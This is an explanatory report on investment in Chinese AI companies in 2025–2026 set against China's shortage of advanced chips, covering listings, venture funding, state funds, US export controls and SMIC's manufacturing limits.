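# Investment in Chinese AI in Early 2026 and the Shortage of Chips

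## What was reported in February 2026, and why it is puzzling

Investment in Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) rose through 2025 and into early 2026, while Chinese factories made only a small fraction of the advanced chips the industry needs. Meaghan Tobin (2026) reported both in the *New York Times* on 14 February 2026, in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It's Still Not Enough*.

Tobin reported that the Chinese government had spent more than $150 billion over more than a decade on learning to make cutting-edge chips at home. Tobin also reported that shares in Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud computing business, had gained more than 94 percent in 2025, and that two developers of AI models, Zhipu and MiniMax, had raised more than $1 billion in January 2026 by listing their shares in Hong Kong.

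China's chip production, however, lagged far behind that of foreign firms. Tim Fist, a director at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Tobin that Chinese companies would probably make 2 percent as many AI chips in 2026 as foreign firms, and that foreign firms would make 70 times as much memory capacity. Huawei, the telecommunications company that leads China's chip effort, said it needed almost two more years to match what the American company Nvidia was already selling. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, was struggling to make enough chips, and Tobin described the ones it made as prone to defects and heavy on electricity. When executives from Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu met at Tsinghua University in Beijing that January, they agreed that one of the companies in the room could soon lead the world, but a lack of fast chips was holding them back.

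The three money figures measure different things. The $150 billion is past state spending on the chip industry, about $15 billion a year. The Alibaba figure is a share price, and it is wrong, at least for the year it is supposed to describe. Only the $1 billion from the listings is new cash for AI developers.

### How much Alibaba's shares rose

Alibaba's shares trade in Hong Kong and New York, where one American depositary share (ADS) represents eight ordinary shares. In Hong Kong they closed at HK$81.30 on the first trading day of 2025, according to AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Plunging 436 Pts on 1st Trading Day of 2025* (2025). Chen (2025), in *Hong Kong stocks started 2025 with a fall of over 2 percent*, put Alibaba's drop that day at 1.33 percent, so the last close of 2024 was HK$82.40. On the first trading day of 2026 the shares rose HK$6.20 to HK$149, according to RTHK's *HK stocks soar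 as AI optimism spills over into 2026* (2026), so the last close of 2025 was HK$142.80. The New York prices are calculated the same way, from Barchart for the end of 2024 and from Dow Jones Newswires' *Alibaba Up Over 10%, on Pace for Largest Percent Increase* (2026) for the end of 2025.

| Listing | Last close of 2024 | Last close of 2025 | Change | Price needed for a 94 percent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
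| Hong Kong | HK$82.40 | HK$142.80 | +73.3% | HK$159.86 |
| New York | $84.79 | $146.58 | +72.9% | $164.49 |

Neither listing comes close to 94 percent, and three other ways of calculating the gain also fall short. *Alibaba* (2026), from the minor price site ProfitBridge, gives a gain of 75.8 percent with dividends included. Starting from the lowest price of the year, $80.06 in January 2025, yields about 83 percent. Using the price just before Tobin's report appeared yields some 80 percent. Trading Economics' *Alibaba Stock Price Hits 16-week Low* (2025) lists that price in a later entry as $152.93 on 13 February 2026, and the gain is measured from the end of 2024.

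The reported figure does fit the autumn of 2025. The New York close of $164.25 on 22 September, from TipRanks' *Alibaba (BABA) Historical Prices*, was 93.7 percent above the end of 2024. TipRanks' *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd. (9988) Historical Prices* lists Hong Kong closes that put the gain within about two percentage points of 94 percent on several days between mid-September and mid-October. A Benzinga headline of 17 October, *Alibaba Stock Surges 95% As Company Doubles Down On AI, Cloud* (2025), gave almost the same year-to-date gain. The most likely explanation is that a year-to-date figure from those weeks was later mistaken for the full-year gain, though the price record cannot prove this.

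A rise of 73 percent is still very large for a company of Alibaba's size, so Tobin's general picture holds after the correction. But the correction shows how fast the measure changes. In New York the shares closed at a high of $189.34 on 2 October 2025 and at $94.81, almost exactly half that, on 26 June 2026. On 15 October 2026 etnet (2026) quoted them in Hong Kong at HK$107.10, 25 percent below their price at the end of 2025 and 30 percent above their price at the end of 2024.

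### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations at once. This suits AI because a model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and nearly everything a computer does with a model is multiplying and adding those numbers. In training, the computer passes text through the model repeatedly and adjusts the parameters slightly each time. When someone asks the finished model a question, the computer runs the question through the same parameters to produce each fragment of the answer.

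Some rough arithmetic gives the scale. A common rule of thumb for training is six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion fragments therefore needs

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ calculations.

Nvidia's H200 has a "total processing performance" of 15,832, according to Yahoo Finance's *Why Nvidia's H200 is unlikely to derail chip ambitions of China's Huawei*. This measure, used in US export rules, is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. With 16-bit numbers, it comes to about 990 trillion calculations a second. If the chip sustains 40 percent of that, since it spends much of its time waiting for data, one H200 would take about 720 years to train the model, and ten thousand would take about 26 days.

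High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces this waiting. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor, so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. With slow memory, a fast processor is idle much of the time. Capacity also matters. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. An H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so storing one copy takes eight chips. A popular service runs many copies at once, and it needs more chips as it gains users, long after training has ended.

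A data centre is the building that houses all this, together with the cables that let the chips work as one machine, the cooling and the power supply. Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that American data centres were reaching gigawatts of power, with hundreds of thousands of AI chips. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

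Chinese companies, including Huawei, have tried to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. The Chinese government has also built what it calls intelligent computing clusters, which are in effect state-run data centres. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had built its latest model entirely with Huawei's chips and software. But linking chips reduces the need for good ones only by using even more ordinary ones, and Tobin reported that better linking had brought limited efficiency gains.

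### What the United States has restricted since 2022

Export controls are rules on what may be sold abroad, and to whom. In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips of the time, the A100 and H100, and restricted the tools for making comparable ones. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had slower links between chips to stay within the limits, and Chinese firms stockpiled it, according to TBPN Digest (2025), a news-summary site. A year later the government tightened the limits to cover the A800 too. It added HBM to the controls in December 2024. In April 2025 it stopped unrestricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in the summer.

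The controls on tools may matter more in the long run because they limit what China can make for itself. The Dutch company ASML builds machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. Before 2022, American officials began lobbying the Dutch government to block shipments, and no Chinese company has been able to buy ASML's most advanced machines since.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the chip rules and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which at the time outperformed every AI chip from a Chinese company. When Tobin wrote, it was unclear whether Chinese companies would get it in large numbers. The US tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries, as Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* for the Chinese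 state newspaper *Global Times*. Later that month Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that controls would tighten further if Washington confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

In most markets, a buyer facing a shortage can offer a higher price. Export controls largely remove that option for Chinese companies, which can't lawfully buy chips that Nvidia has no licence to sell them, however much money they have.

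### Four meanings of "money going into AI"

Much of the disagreement about Chinese AI investment arises because people use "investment" to mean a higher share price, money raised, money committed or money spent on equipment. There are examples of all four at Alibaba.

When an investor buys an Alibaba share on the stock exchange, the cash goes to the seller. Investors in mainland China bought a net HK$61 billion of the shares in September 2025 through the trading links with Hong Kong, The Edge Singapore reported, and that money went to other shareholders. Alibaba's market value rose by more than $50 billion on the first day of that month after strong results, according to Fortune (2025). Alibaba's *Share Repurchase Update as of December 31, 2024* (2025) put the number of shares at the equivalent of 2,315 million ADSs. Each ADS gained $61.79 during 2025, so at that share count the company's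 market value grew by about $143 billion over the year. None of this gain was cash that Alibaba could spend on chips. Alibaba had also been spending cash to buy back its own shares, including $1.3 billion in the last quarter of 2024 alone.

Money raised is cash the company receives from selling new shares or borrowing, and a high share price helps with both. Benzinga's *Alibaba Stock Pops 6% In Hong Kong* (2025) reports that Alibaba raised $3.2 billion from a bond in September 2025, during the rally. To raise the same amount by selling new shares, it would have had to issue about 38 million ADSs, or 1.6 percent of the company, at the end-2024 price, but only about 22 million, or 0.9 percent, at the end-2025 price. At a higher share price, existing owners give up less of the company for the same cash. Lenders can also ask for less interest, because a company that could easily sell shares to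 repay its debts is a safer borrower.

However, a rise in a company's share price can help it raise money only if it sells shares after the rise. Shanghai Biren Technology, a designer of AI chips, listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, and RTHK reported that its shares closed that day up 76 percent at HK$34.46. Investors in the offering had therefore paid about HK$19.60 a share, which Biren received, less fees. The other HK$14.90 or so was a gain for those investors.

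Money committed is only promised or planned, so a company can spread the spending over more years, or leave the plan unfinished if the chips don't arrive. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the company was pressing ahead with a three-year, 380 billion yuan programme of AI infrastructure (about $53 billion) and meant to spend more. The shares rose more than 10 percent during the day, according to investingLive's *Alibaba shares surge more than 10% as CEO announces increased AI spending* (2025), so the announcement raised the share price before Alibaba had spent any of the extra money. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, an average of about $160 billion each, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

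Only the money spent on equipment buys chips. Companies record it as capital spending, meaning spending on things that last. Capital spending overstates the amount spent on chips because it also covers land, buildings and power equipment. It also leaves out what companies pay to rent computing power. Zhipu and MiniMax rent most of theirs from cloud companies, and Tobin found from their stock exchange filings that both were spending far more on computing power than they earned in revenue. They record the rent as a running cost, and the chips appear in the accounts of whoever owns the data centre.

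### The puzzle and five answers to it

Investors bought existing and new shares in Chinese AI companies, and the companies announced larger plans, even though chips, their most important input, were scarce. The Chinese government had spent more than a decade and $150 billion without ending the shortage. Investors might reasonably have stayed away, since a cloud company that can't get chips can't rent them out, and a developer without computing power trains smaller models and serves fewer users. The questions are why they invested anyway and what the companies could buy with the money.

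Five answers are in play:

1. Chip supply caps what money can do, so that beyond some point extra cash sits in the bank, pushes up prices or goes on something other than computing power.
2. The shortage itself attracts the money, because whoever manages to make the missing chips in China will have a large market with its strongest foreign competitor partly shut out.
3. Chinese companies can get computing power in other ways, by renting it, importing permitted chips or writing software that needs less of it, so that domestic chip output understates what they have to work with.
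4. State policy drives the money, and the government wants self-sufficiency enough to accept returns that a private investor would refuse.
5. Money is itself scarce, and the sums that looked like a flood in February 2026 were small beside what the work costs and what American rivals were spending.

Several of these can be true at once, for different companies or in different months. The first and the fifth are harder to combine, because a company limited by chip supply should have cash left over, while a company limited by money should be passing up chips it could legally buy.

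## Who raised money, and how much of it could be spent

Four Chinese AI model developers raised about $2.5 billion in the first weeks of 2026 through two stock market listings and two private rounds. Including their earlier savings, they held about $4 billion to $5 billion that spring. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax then raised more than $18 billion between June and September, months after Tobin's report appeared. The state funds often cited beside these figures are larger, but their headline sizes are commitments to be paid out over years.

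### The Zhipu and MiniMax listings

Zhipu began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. Before trading started, each sold shares at a set price in an initial public offering (IPO). Zhipu sold its shares at HK$116.20 each and raised HK$4.35 billion (about $558 million), according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised it. MiniMax sold 29.2 million shares at HK$165 each, the top of its price range, and raised HK$4.82 billion ($619 million), according to DealStreetAsia's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax Group raises $619m in Hong Kong IPO*. MiniMax had originally offered about 25.4 million shares.

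Large "cornerstone" investors had promised more than half of this by agreeing to buy a fixed amount before each offer opened to everyone else. Eleven of them put HK$2.98 billion into Zhipu, or 69 percent of its total. At MiniMax, 14 cornerstone investors, including Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, committed HK$2.72 billion, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax IPO oversubscribed 1,209 times*.

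The number of shares that small investors applied for at Zhipu and MiniMax is a poor guide to how much money was available. They applied for 1,159 times the shares available to them at Zhipu, according to Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026), and 1,837 times at MiniMax, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Startup MiniMax Pops in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). Small investors who expect to get a tiny fraction of their order ask for far more than they want, using money that brokers lend them for a few days, and nearly all of that money goes back. KrASIA counted HK$253.3 billion of orders placed with borrowed money for MiniMax, 1,209 times the public part of the offer at that point. This implies that the public part was only HK$210 million, or 5 percent of the HK$4.19 billion that MiniMax then planned to raise.

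Zhipu's shares rose fairly modestly on their first day of trading. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, put the price at HK$131.50, while Yicai's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* gives a close of HK$130.60, up 12.4 percent. The higher figure is more likely, since The Exchange Asia's *MiniMax Stock Doubles In Hong Kong Trading Debut* also has Zhipu up 13 percent. AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026) reported that MiniMax closed its first day up 109 percent, which put its shares at about HK$345. By that evening, buyers in the offering had paper gains of about HK$5.3 billion, more than MiniMax had raised.

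In February, Zhipu's banks used an option to take another 5.6 million shares at the offer price. This brought in HK$632.6 million after fees, according to the company, which is registered as Knowledge Atlas Technology. In all, the listing raised HK$5.0 billion, or HK$4.9 billion after costs.

### Chapter 18C and the choice of Hong Kong

Neither company had made much money from its models, and both were losing a great deal. They could list because Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's rules admits "specialist technology" companies before they turn a profit. Only 17 of roughly 350 public applications in early February 2026 used this route, according to Caixin's *Global Capital, Chinese AI Converge in Hong Kong* (2026), though more companies had probably applied confidentially.

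Chapter 18C sorts companies by revenue. One that earns less than HK$250 million a year counts as "pre-commercial", and its stock name carries the letter P to alert investors. MiniMax started in this class. Its revenue of $79 million in 2025 took it over the threshold, and it lost the P in March 2026, as MiniMax's *The Stock Exchange's Approval of the Company as a Commercial Company* records. The rule also stops insiders from selling their shares as soon as an unproven company lists. MiniMax's founders may not sell until January 2027, a year after the listing, and the early investors miHoYo (a games company) and IDG (a venture capital firm) had to hold their shares until July 2026.

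Zhipu started preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in April 2025, but it heard nothing back from the national securities regulator and had switched to Hong Kong by mid-December, Caixin reported. Listing there was much faster. The four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in early January, two of them chip designers, began trading about three weeks after their hearings at the exchange.

Tng and George (2026), in *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market*, a study for the data company PitchBook, add that political pressure had steered Chinese companies away from American exchanges. They also cite the recovery in share prices, with an index of Chinese companies in Hong Kong up more than 50 percent from its 2024 low. The chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX raised a combined 11.5 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market in December 2025, according to Caixin, so Tng and George go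 too far in describing listings of AI companies there as "effectively zero". They themselves count Moore Threads as an AI company. Shanghai was evidently accepting listings from AI chip designers while Zhipu was still waiting for an answer.

### Venture capital was flat until 2026

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares. Using PitchBook's figures, Tng and George put venture investment in Chinese AI at a peak of $23.3 billion in 2021, $7.8 billion in 2023, $11.0 billion in 2024 and $10.5 billion in 2025. These totals do not show a flood of money in 2025. AI's share of Chinese venture capital rose from 11.7 percent in 2023 to 19.6 percent in 2025, partly because venture investment outside AI shrank, by about a quarter as the totals and percentages imply.

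The pace changed in 2026. By 12 April, investors had already put in $9.1 billion, almost as much as in the whole of 2025, through 286 deals instead of 1,013. Four deals made up 45 percent of it:

| Company | Business | Amount | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokid | Augmented-reality glasses and robotics software | $2,000 million | 28 January |
| Earendil Labs | AI for biotechnology | $787 million | 23 March |
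| Moonshot | AI models | $700 million | 20 January |
| StepFun | AI models | $567 million | 6 January |

Moonshot and StepFun together received $1.27 billion, or 14 percent of the total. PitchBook defines AI broadly, and much of the money it counts would never have bought a large stock of AI chips. The biggest Chinese AI deal it counted in 2024 was a $1.5 billion round for Avatr, which makes electric cars.

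The typical deal remained small, with a median of $7.4 million in early 2026. A few large rounds pulled the average up to $199 million. If that average covers only deals of known size, as such averages normally do, PitchBook knew the size of about 46 of the 286 deals. The true total could then be noticeably higher, though companies seldom keep a very large round secret for long.

Younger companies had a harder time raising money. Early-stage deals brought in $3.3 billion in 2025, down from $10.4 billion in 2021. Venture funds also had trouble finding backers. Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* (2026) reported that they were seeking about 2.5 times as much money as investors were offering, and that the ten largest fund managers had collected about 80 percent of the money that funds raised in 2025.

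Foreign investors had largely withdrawn by 2023. Deals with at least one foreign participant made up 9 to 10 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals at their peak between 2018 and 2021, but only 3.7 percent in 2023. The share was 7.1 percent in 2025 and 21.6 percent in early 2026, according to Tng and George's chart. The 2026 figure comes from only about eight deals, or 2.9 percent of the total, and the measure counts the whole of a round even if the foreign investor supplied a small part of it. One or two big rounds could therefore explain the jump, rather than a strong return of foreign investors.

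American law is one reason for the retreat. According to Knowledge Atlas Technology, Zhipu offered its January shares only to buyers who were not "U.S. persons" under an American rule on outbound investment that took effect in January 2025. By July, once the shares were trading, Zhipu's terms allowed sales to large institutions in the United States.

### Where the databases disagree

PitchBook lists a $700 million round for DeepSeek in August 2025, probably by mistake. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, wrote that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it from his own wealth for three years and that it had never taken outside money before 2026. Caixin also described the company as known for avoiding outside money. Without this entry, the total for 2025 falls to $9.8 billion.

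Caixin reported that Moonshot had closed a round of more than $500 million by the end of December 2025, whereas PitchBook lists a $700 million round that closed on 20 January at a valuation of $10 billion. These may be two rounds, or one round that grew before it closed.

Other differences come from definitions. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reported that Tsinghua University counted 638.1 billion yuan (some $88 billion) of equity investment in China in 2024, including 91.5 billion yuan for information technology. PitchBook's figures imply only about $54 billion of venture capital that year. Tsinghua's total includes private equity, which also invests in mature companies, and information technology covers much more than AI.

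PitchBook's database shows $25.9 billion of "exit value" for Chinese AI by 12 April 2026. An exit is the point at which early investors can sell their shares, usually a stock market listing. Exit value appears to measure what the companies were worth, not how much they raised. The four AI companies that listed in Hong Kong in January had a combined value of about $24 billion and raised $2.4 billion ($2.3 billion according to Caixin). Treating exit value as money raised would therefore overstate the amount raised about tenfold.

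### State funds: large commitments, slower payments

The Chinese state has the largest pools of money. The third phase of the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the national chip fund, dates from May 2024 and has a size of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. The government added an AI industry fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025 and a venture guidance fund of 100 billion yuan in December 2025. (A guidance fund steers other people's money as well as its own into chosen industries.)

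These fund sizes are the sums that backers have promised. Backers usually pay in instalments as the managers find investments, and the managers then put the money into companies or into smaller funds that choose companies themselves. An AI company may not receive any cash until years after the announcement. If the chip fund invested its 344 billion yuan evenly over ten years, for example, it would invest about $5 billion a year, mostly in chipmaking. Adding the three sizes together would not give a reliable total, because one state fund can invest in another.

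When the government was planning the guidance fund in 2025, officials wanted it to draw in nearly 1 trillion yuan of regional and private capital, according to China Banking News. That is about ten times the fund's own size, and nobody had committed most of it at that point. The same article gives the government's 2025 science and technology budget as 1.24 trillion yuan, but this covers all of science. Shenzhen has a fund specifically for AI and robotics, which is far smaller, at 10 billion yuan.

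Some state money reached AI companies. Tng and George found that government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, up from fewer than ten a year before 2018. In May 2026 Caixin reported that state-backed investors were the main source of new money for China's private funds, and that the national chip fund had been invited to join DeepSeek's round. So the state's share of the private rounds is probably substantial, but adding fund sizes to those rounds would count the same money twice.

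### Cash in hand in spring 2026

The figures for what the model companies could have spent that spring come from the published accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax and from Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who told staff at the end of December that the company had more than 10 billion yuan. For Zhipu, the table adds 486 million yuan of deposits and short-term investments to the 2,259 million yuan of cash reported in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* already includes similar items in its cash balance. The conversions use 7 yuan and HK$7.79 to the dollar, roughly the rates of January 2026.

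| Company | Held at end of 2025 | New cash, January to mid-April 2026 | Total before 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | $0.39 billion | $0.63 billion | $1.02 billion |
| MiniMax | $1.05 billion | $0.59 billion | $1.64 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.43 billion | $0.70 billion | $2.13 billion |
| StepFun | Unknown | $0.57 billion | At least $0.57 billion |
| Total | $2.87 billion | $2.49 billion | $5.36 billion |

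The figures for new cash at Zhipu and MiniMax are after fees. The MiniMax figure is the HK$4.6 billion Caixin reported, which is consistent with the HK$4.82 billion offering less its costs.

The total includes money the companies spent in the meantime. Zhipu and MiniMax together probably spent about $0.5 billion by the end of March, if their spending was even through the first half of the year. Moonshot and StepFun must have spent something too. If PitchBook's January round for Moonshot is the one that closed in December, the table also counts $0.7 billion twice. The companies therefore had an estimated $4 billion to $5 billion in hand, of which $1.8 billion to $2.5 billion was new. The table omits DeepSeek because it still depended on Liang's fortune.

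Zhipu also had 5.2 billion yuan (about $750 million) of unused bank credit at the end of 2025. Even so, the four Chinese companies held less than three days' worth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on AI in 2026, which was about $1.8 billion a day.

### The larger sums came in the summer

Private investors were soon offering much more. In May 2026 Caixin reported that Moonshot had finished a round at a valuation of $8 billion and immediately opened another at $17 billion, later $18 billion. StepFun expected to raise nearly $2.5 billion at a valuation of about $10 billion. These valuations are estimates of what a whole company is worth, based on what investors pay for a small part of it, so they can double in a few months without investors putting in much cash.

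DeepSeek was also sounding out investors in May, at a valuation of about 300 billion yuan ($44 billion). The possible buyers included state-backed funds and Tencent but no foreigners. Dina reported that by the end of June it had closed the round with $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, the largest first fundraising by any Chinese startup. The round equals 70 percent of PitchBook's total for all Chinese AI companies in 2025. The money came in through a partnership that Liang controls, and investors cannot sell for five years. Liang changed his mind about raising money after the American company Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April. He concluded that building a rival would take far more data and computing power than DeepSeek could afford.

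Zhipu and MiniMax went back to the stock market in July. Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares to institutions at HK$1,588 each, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026), and completed the sale on 13 July, according to the company's *Completion of Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). Because the price was almost 14 times that of its January listing, Zhipu received HK$31.4 billion, more than six times as much as in January, from fewer than half as many shares. The Standard (2026) reported that technology companies' sales of new shares in Hong Kong could reach HK$68 billion that month, of which Zhipu's sale would be nearly half.

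MiniMax raised HK$16 billion (about $2 billion) in the same week, HK$9.5 billion from new shares and HK$6.5 billion from convertible bonds. A convertible bond is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares at a set price. MiniMax pays no interest on these bonds, and lenders who don't want shares at HK$335 each can ask for their money back in 2027.

In September Zhipu raised another $5 billion. It sold 21.97 million shares at HK$714, less than half the July price, and borrowed 20.14 billion yuan ($3 billion) through convertible bonds, according to Dina (2026), in *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*. TMTPost's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026) reported that both sales were complete by 18 September. Buyers of the bonds accepted a return of zero or slightly less in exchange for the right to convert them into shares at HK$892.50 each. Unless the shares trade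 above that price, Zhipu will probably have to repay the 20 billion yuan in September 2027, within a year of borrowing it.

Two more listings were only plans. Caixin (2026) reported in June that Zhipu had said it would seek about 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, with 12 billion of it for model development, and that MiniMax was also exploring a Shanghai listing.

| Channel | Amount | Date | Status | Source |
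|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Committed | Official figures |
| National AI industry fund | 60 billion yuan | January 2025 | Committed | Official figures |
| Venture guidance fund | 100 billion yuan | December 2025 | Committed | Official figures |
| Venture capital, all Chinese AI | $10.5 billion | 2025 | Raised | Tng and George |
| Venture capital, all Chinese AI | $9.1 billion | 1 January to 12 April 2026 | Raised | Tng and George |
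| Zhipu listing | HK$5.0 billion | January and February 2026 | Raised; HK$4.6 billion spent by 30 June | Knowledge Atlas Technology |
| MiniMax listing | HK$4.8 billion | January 2026 | Raised | DealStreetAsia |
| StepFun private round | Nearly $2.5 billion | May 2026 | Expected | Caixin |
| Zhipu listing in Shanghai | 15 billion yuan | June 2026 | Planned | Caixin |
| DeepSeek private round | $7.4 billion | June 2026 | Raised | Dina |
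| Zhipu share sale | HK$31.4 billion | July 2026 | Raised | Knowledge Atlas Technology |
| MiniMax shares and bonds | HK$16.0 billion | July 2026 | Raised, 41 percent as debt | MiniMax |
| Zhipu shares and bonds | $5.0 billion | September 2026 | Raised, 60 percent as debt | Dina |

### How fast Zhipu and MiniMax spent it

By 30 June, less than six months after its listing, Zhipu had used HK$4,588 million of the HK$4,896 million it raised after costs, or 94 percent. The shortage of chips had not, by then, left the company with cash it could not spend.

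Yet Zhipu (Knowledge Atlas Technology) was short of computing power throughout this time. It reported in its annual results that demand had exceeded supply since February, even though it had raised the price of developer access to its models by 83 percent since the end of 2025.

Zhipu rents computing power, so it could spend quickly and still run short. It spent 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, of which 1.15 billion went on fees for computing services, according to Caixin. Its capital spending for all of 2025 was only 75 million yuan, about $11 million. The companies it rents from can charge more when computing power is scarce. Zhipu has not published a breakdown of the HK$4.6 billion, so it is unclear how much bought extra computing power and how much went on higher prices for what it already had.

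MiniMax spent more slowly. It started the year with $1,050 million, added about $590 million from the listing and $98 million of bank loans, and had $1,323 million left on 30 June, so it used roughly $415 million. It also began to buy equipment, and the property and equipment in its accounts grew from $1.6 million to $75 million in those six months. Prepayments and similar items grew from $17 million to $266 million. MiniMax does not itemise the prepayments, but reserving computing power would be an obvious use for them. The company planned to put 80 percent of the money it raised in July into infrastructure and model research, including new AI chips, according to Caixin's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Raises HK$16 Billion From Equity, Convertible Bond Sale* (2026).

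The money raised in the summer will be harder to spend than the money raised in January. Zhipu expects to use the HK$31.4 billion from July by the end of 2027, or about HK$1.8 billion a month. That is more than twice its pace in the first half of 2026, even without the $5 billion from September. Some of the money may never go to computing power, because its stated purposes include acquisitions and strategic investments. Zhipu told investors that it might put any money it could not use immediately in short-term bank deposits.

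## The view that chip supply sets the limit

Zhipu told investors in July that it might leave some of its new money in bank deposits. On one view, it will have little choice because there are too few chips to buy. According to this view, Chinese manufacturers could not have made many more AI chips in 2026 at any price, because they lacked machines that foreign governments would not let them buy and were still learning to make the memory. Chris McGuire argues this at length in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress (IFP) and analysts at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reach similar conclusions about output, and some of China's leading AI researchers have complained of the same shortage.

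### What the executives said at Tsinghua

The Tsinghua meeting took place on 10 January 2026, two days after Zhipu, its co-host, began trading in Hong Kong. An abridged translation appears in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated there that American computing power was ten to a hundred times China's. Lin said American companies put a huge part of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, whereas Alibaba used most of its own to serve existing customers. A shortage like this leaves services running but takes computing power away from the experiments that might produce a better model.

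Lin also put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. That estimate is much gloomier than the mood Tobin described.

The other speakers gave chips less weight. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said the main bottlenecks were software and chip production, especially lithography (the printing of circuits), but thought a shortage of people willing to take big research risks mattered more. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that the gap with American models might be widening, and said China's success with openly released models hid this because most American models are closed.

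Translations of Lin's remark also differ. A news report on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, quotes Lin as calling the Chinese side "relatively strapped for cash", while ChinaTalk has "relatively constrained". The first version would suggest a shortage of money, but Lin was probably talking about computing power, because the remark led into a comparison of rich and poor laboratories by how freely they could waste AI chips.

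### Design

China has plenty of chip designers. Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin all sell AI chips. Manufacturing is the main limit on their designs, because designers can use only as many transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating) as the manufacturer can print.

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as many calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Both the 950 and its predecessor, the Ascend 910C, do their calculating on two pieces of silicon, called dies. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres in the 910C and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 400 in the 950. McGuire noticed in Huawei's published plans that the 950 would be weaker than the 910C, and took this as a possible sign of trouble in Chinese factories.

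Huawei also designed the 950 around the memory it could get. It sells the 950PR for processing users' questions, which takes a lot of calculation, and Epoch AI thinks this version uses slower, ordinary memory. The scarce HBM goes into the 950DT, which is for producing answers piece by piece, a task that depends more on fast memory.

With more money, companies can hire more engineers, but the software that runs on the chips takes years to mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. They could not complete a training run, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

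### Manufacture at SMIC

SMIC prints circuits onto wafers, round discs of silicon that it then cuts into dies. ASML's most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), whose short wavelength allows very fine lines. SMIC's older machines use a longer wavelength, so SMIC splits a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of one another. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

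SMIC's best mass-production process still fits fewer transistors into a square millimetre, 113 million according to Epoch AI, compared with 224 million for the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. DW, the German broadcaster, compared China's 7-nanometre-class chips with those TSMC released in 2018. American Affairs describes pressure on SMIC to push its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's designs.

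Errors do more damage to AI chips than to phone chips because the dies are bigger. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies without one, known as the yield, shrinks exponentially with the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 percent. For a die of area A, the same density of defects gives

yield = 0.70^(A ÷ 137).

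That gives a yield of 18 percent for a die of 665 square millimetres and 35 percent for one of 400. Die size probably explains why reported Chinese yields differ so much. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites a yield below 50 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and one of 90 percent for TSMC's. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (IFP, 2025) cites 5 to 20 percent for Ascend chips.

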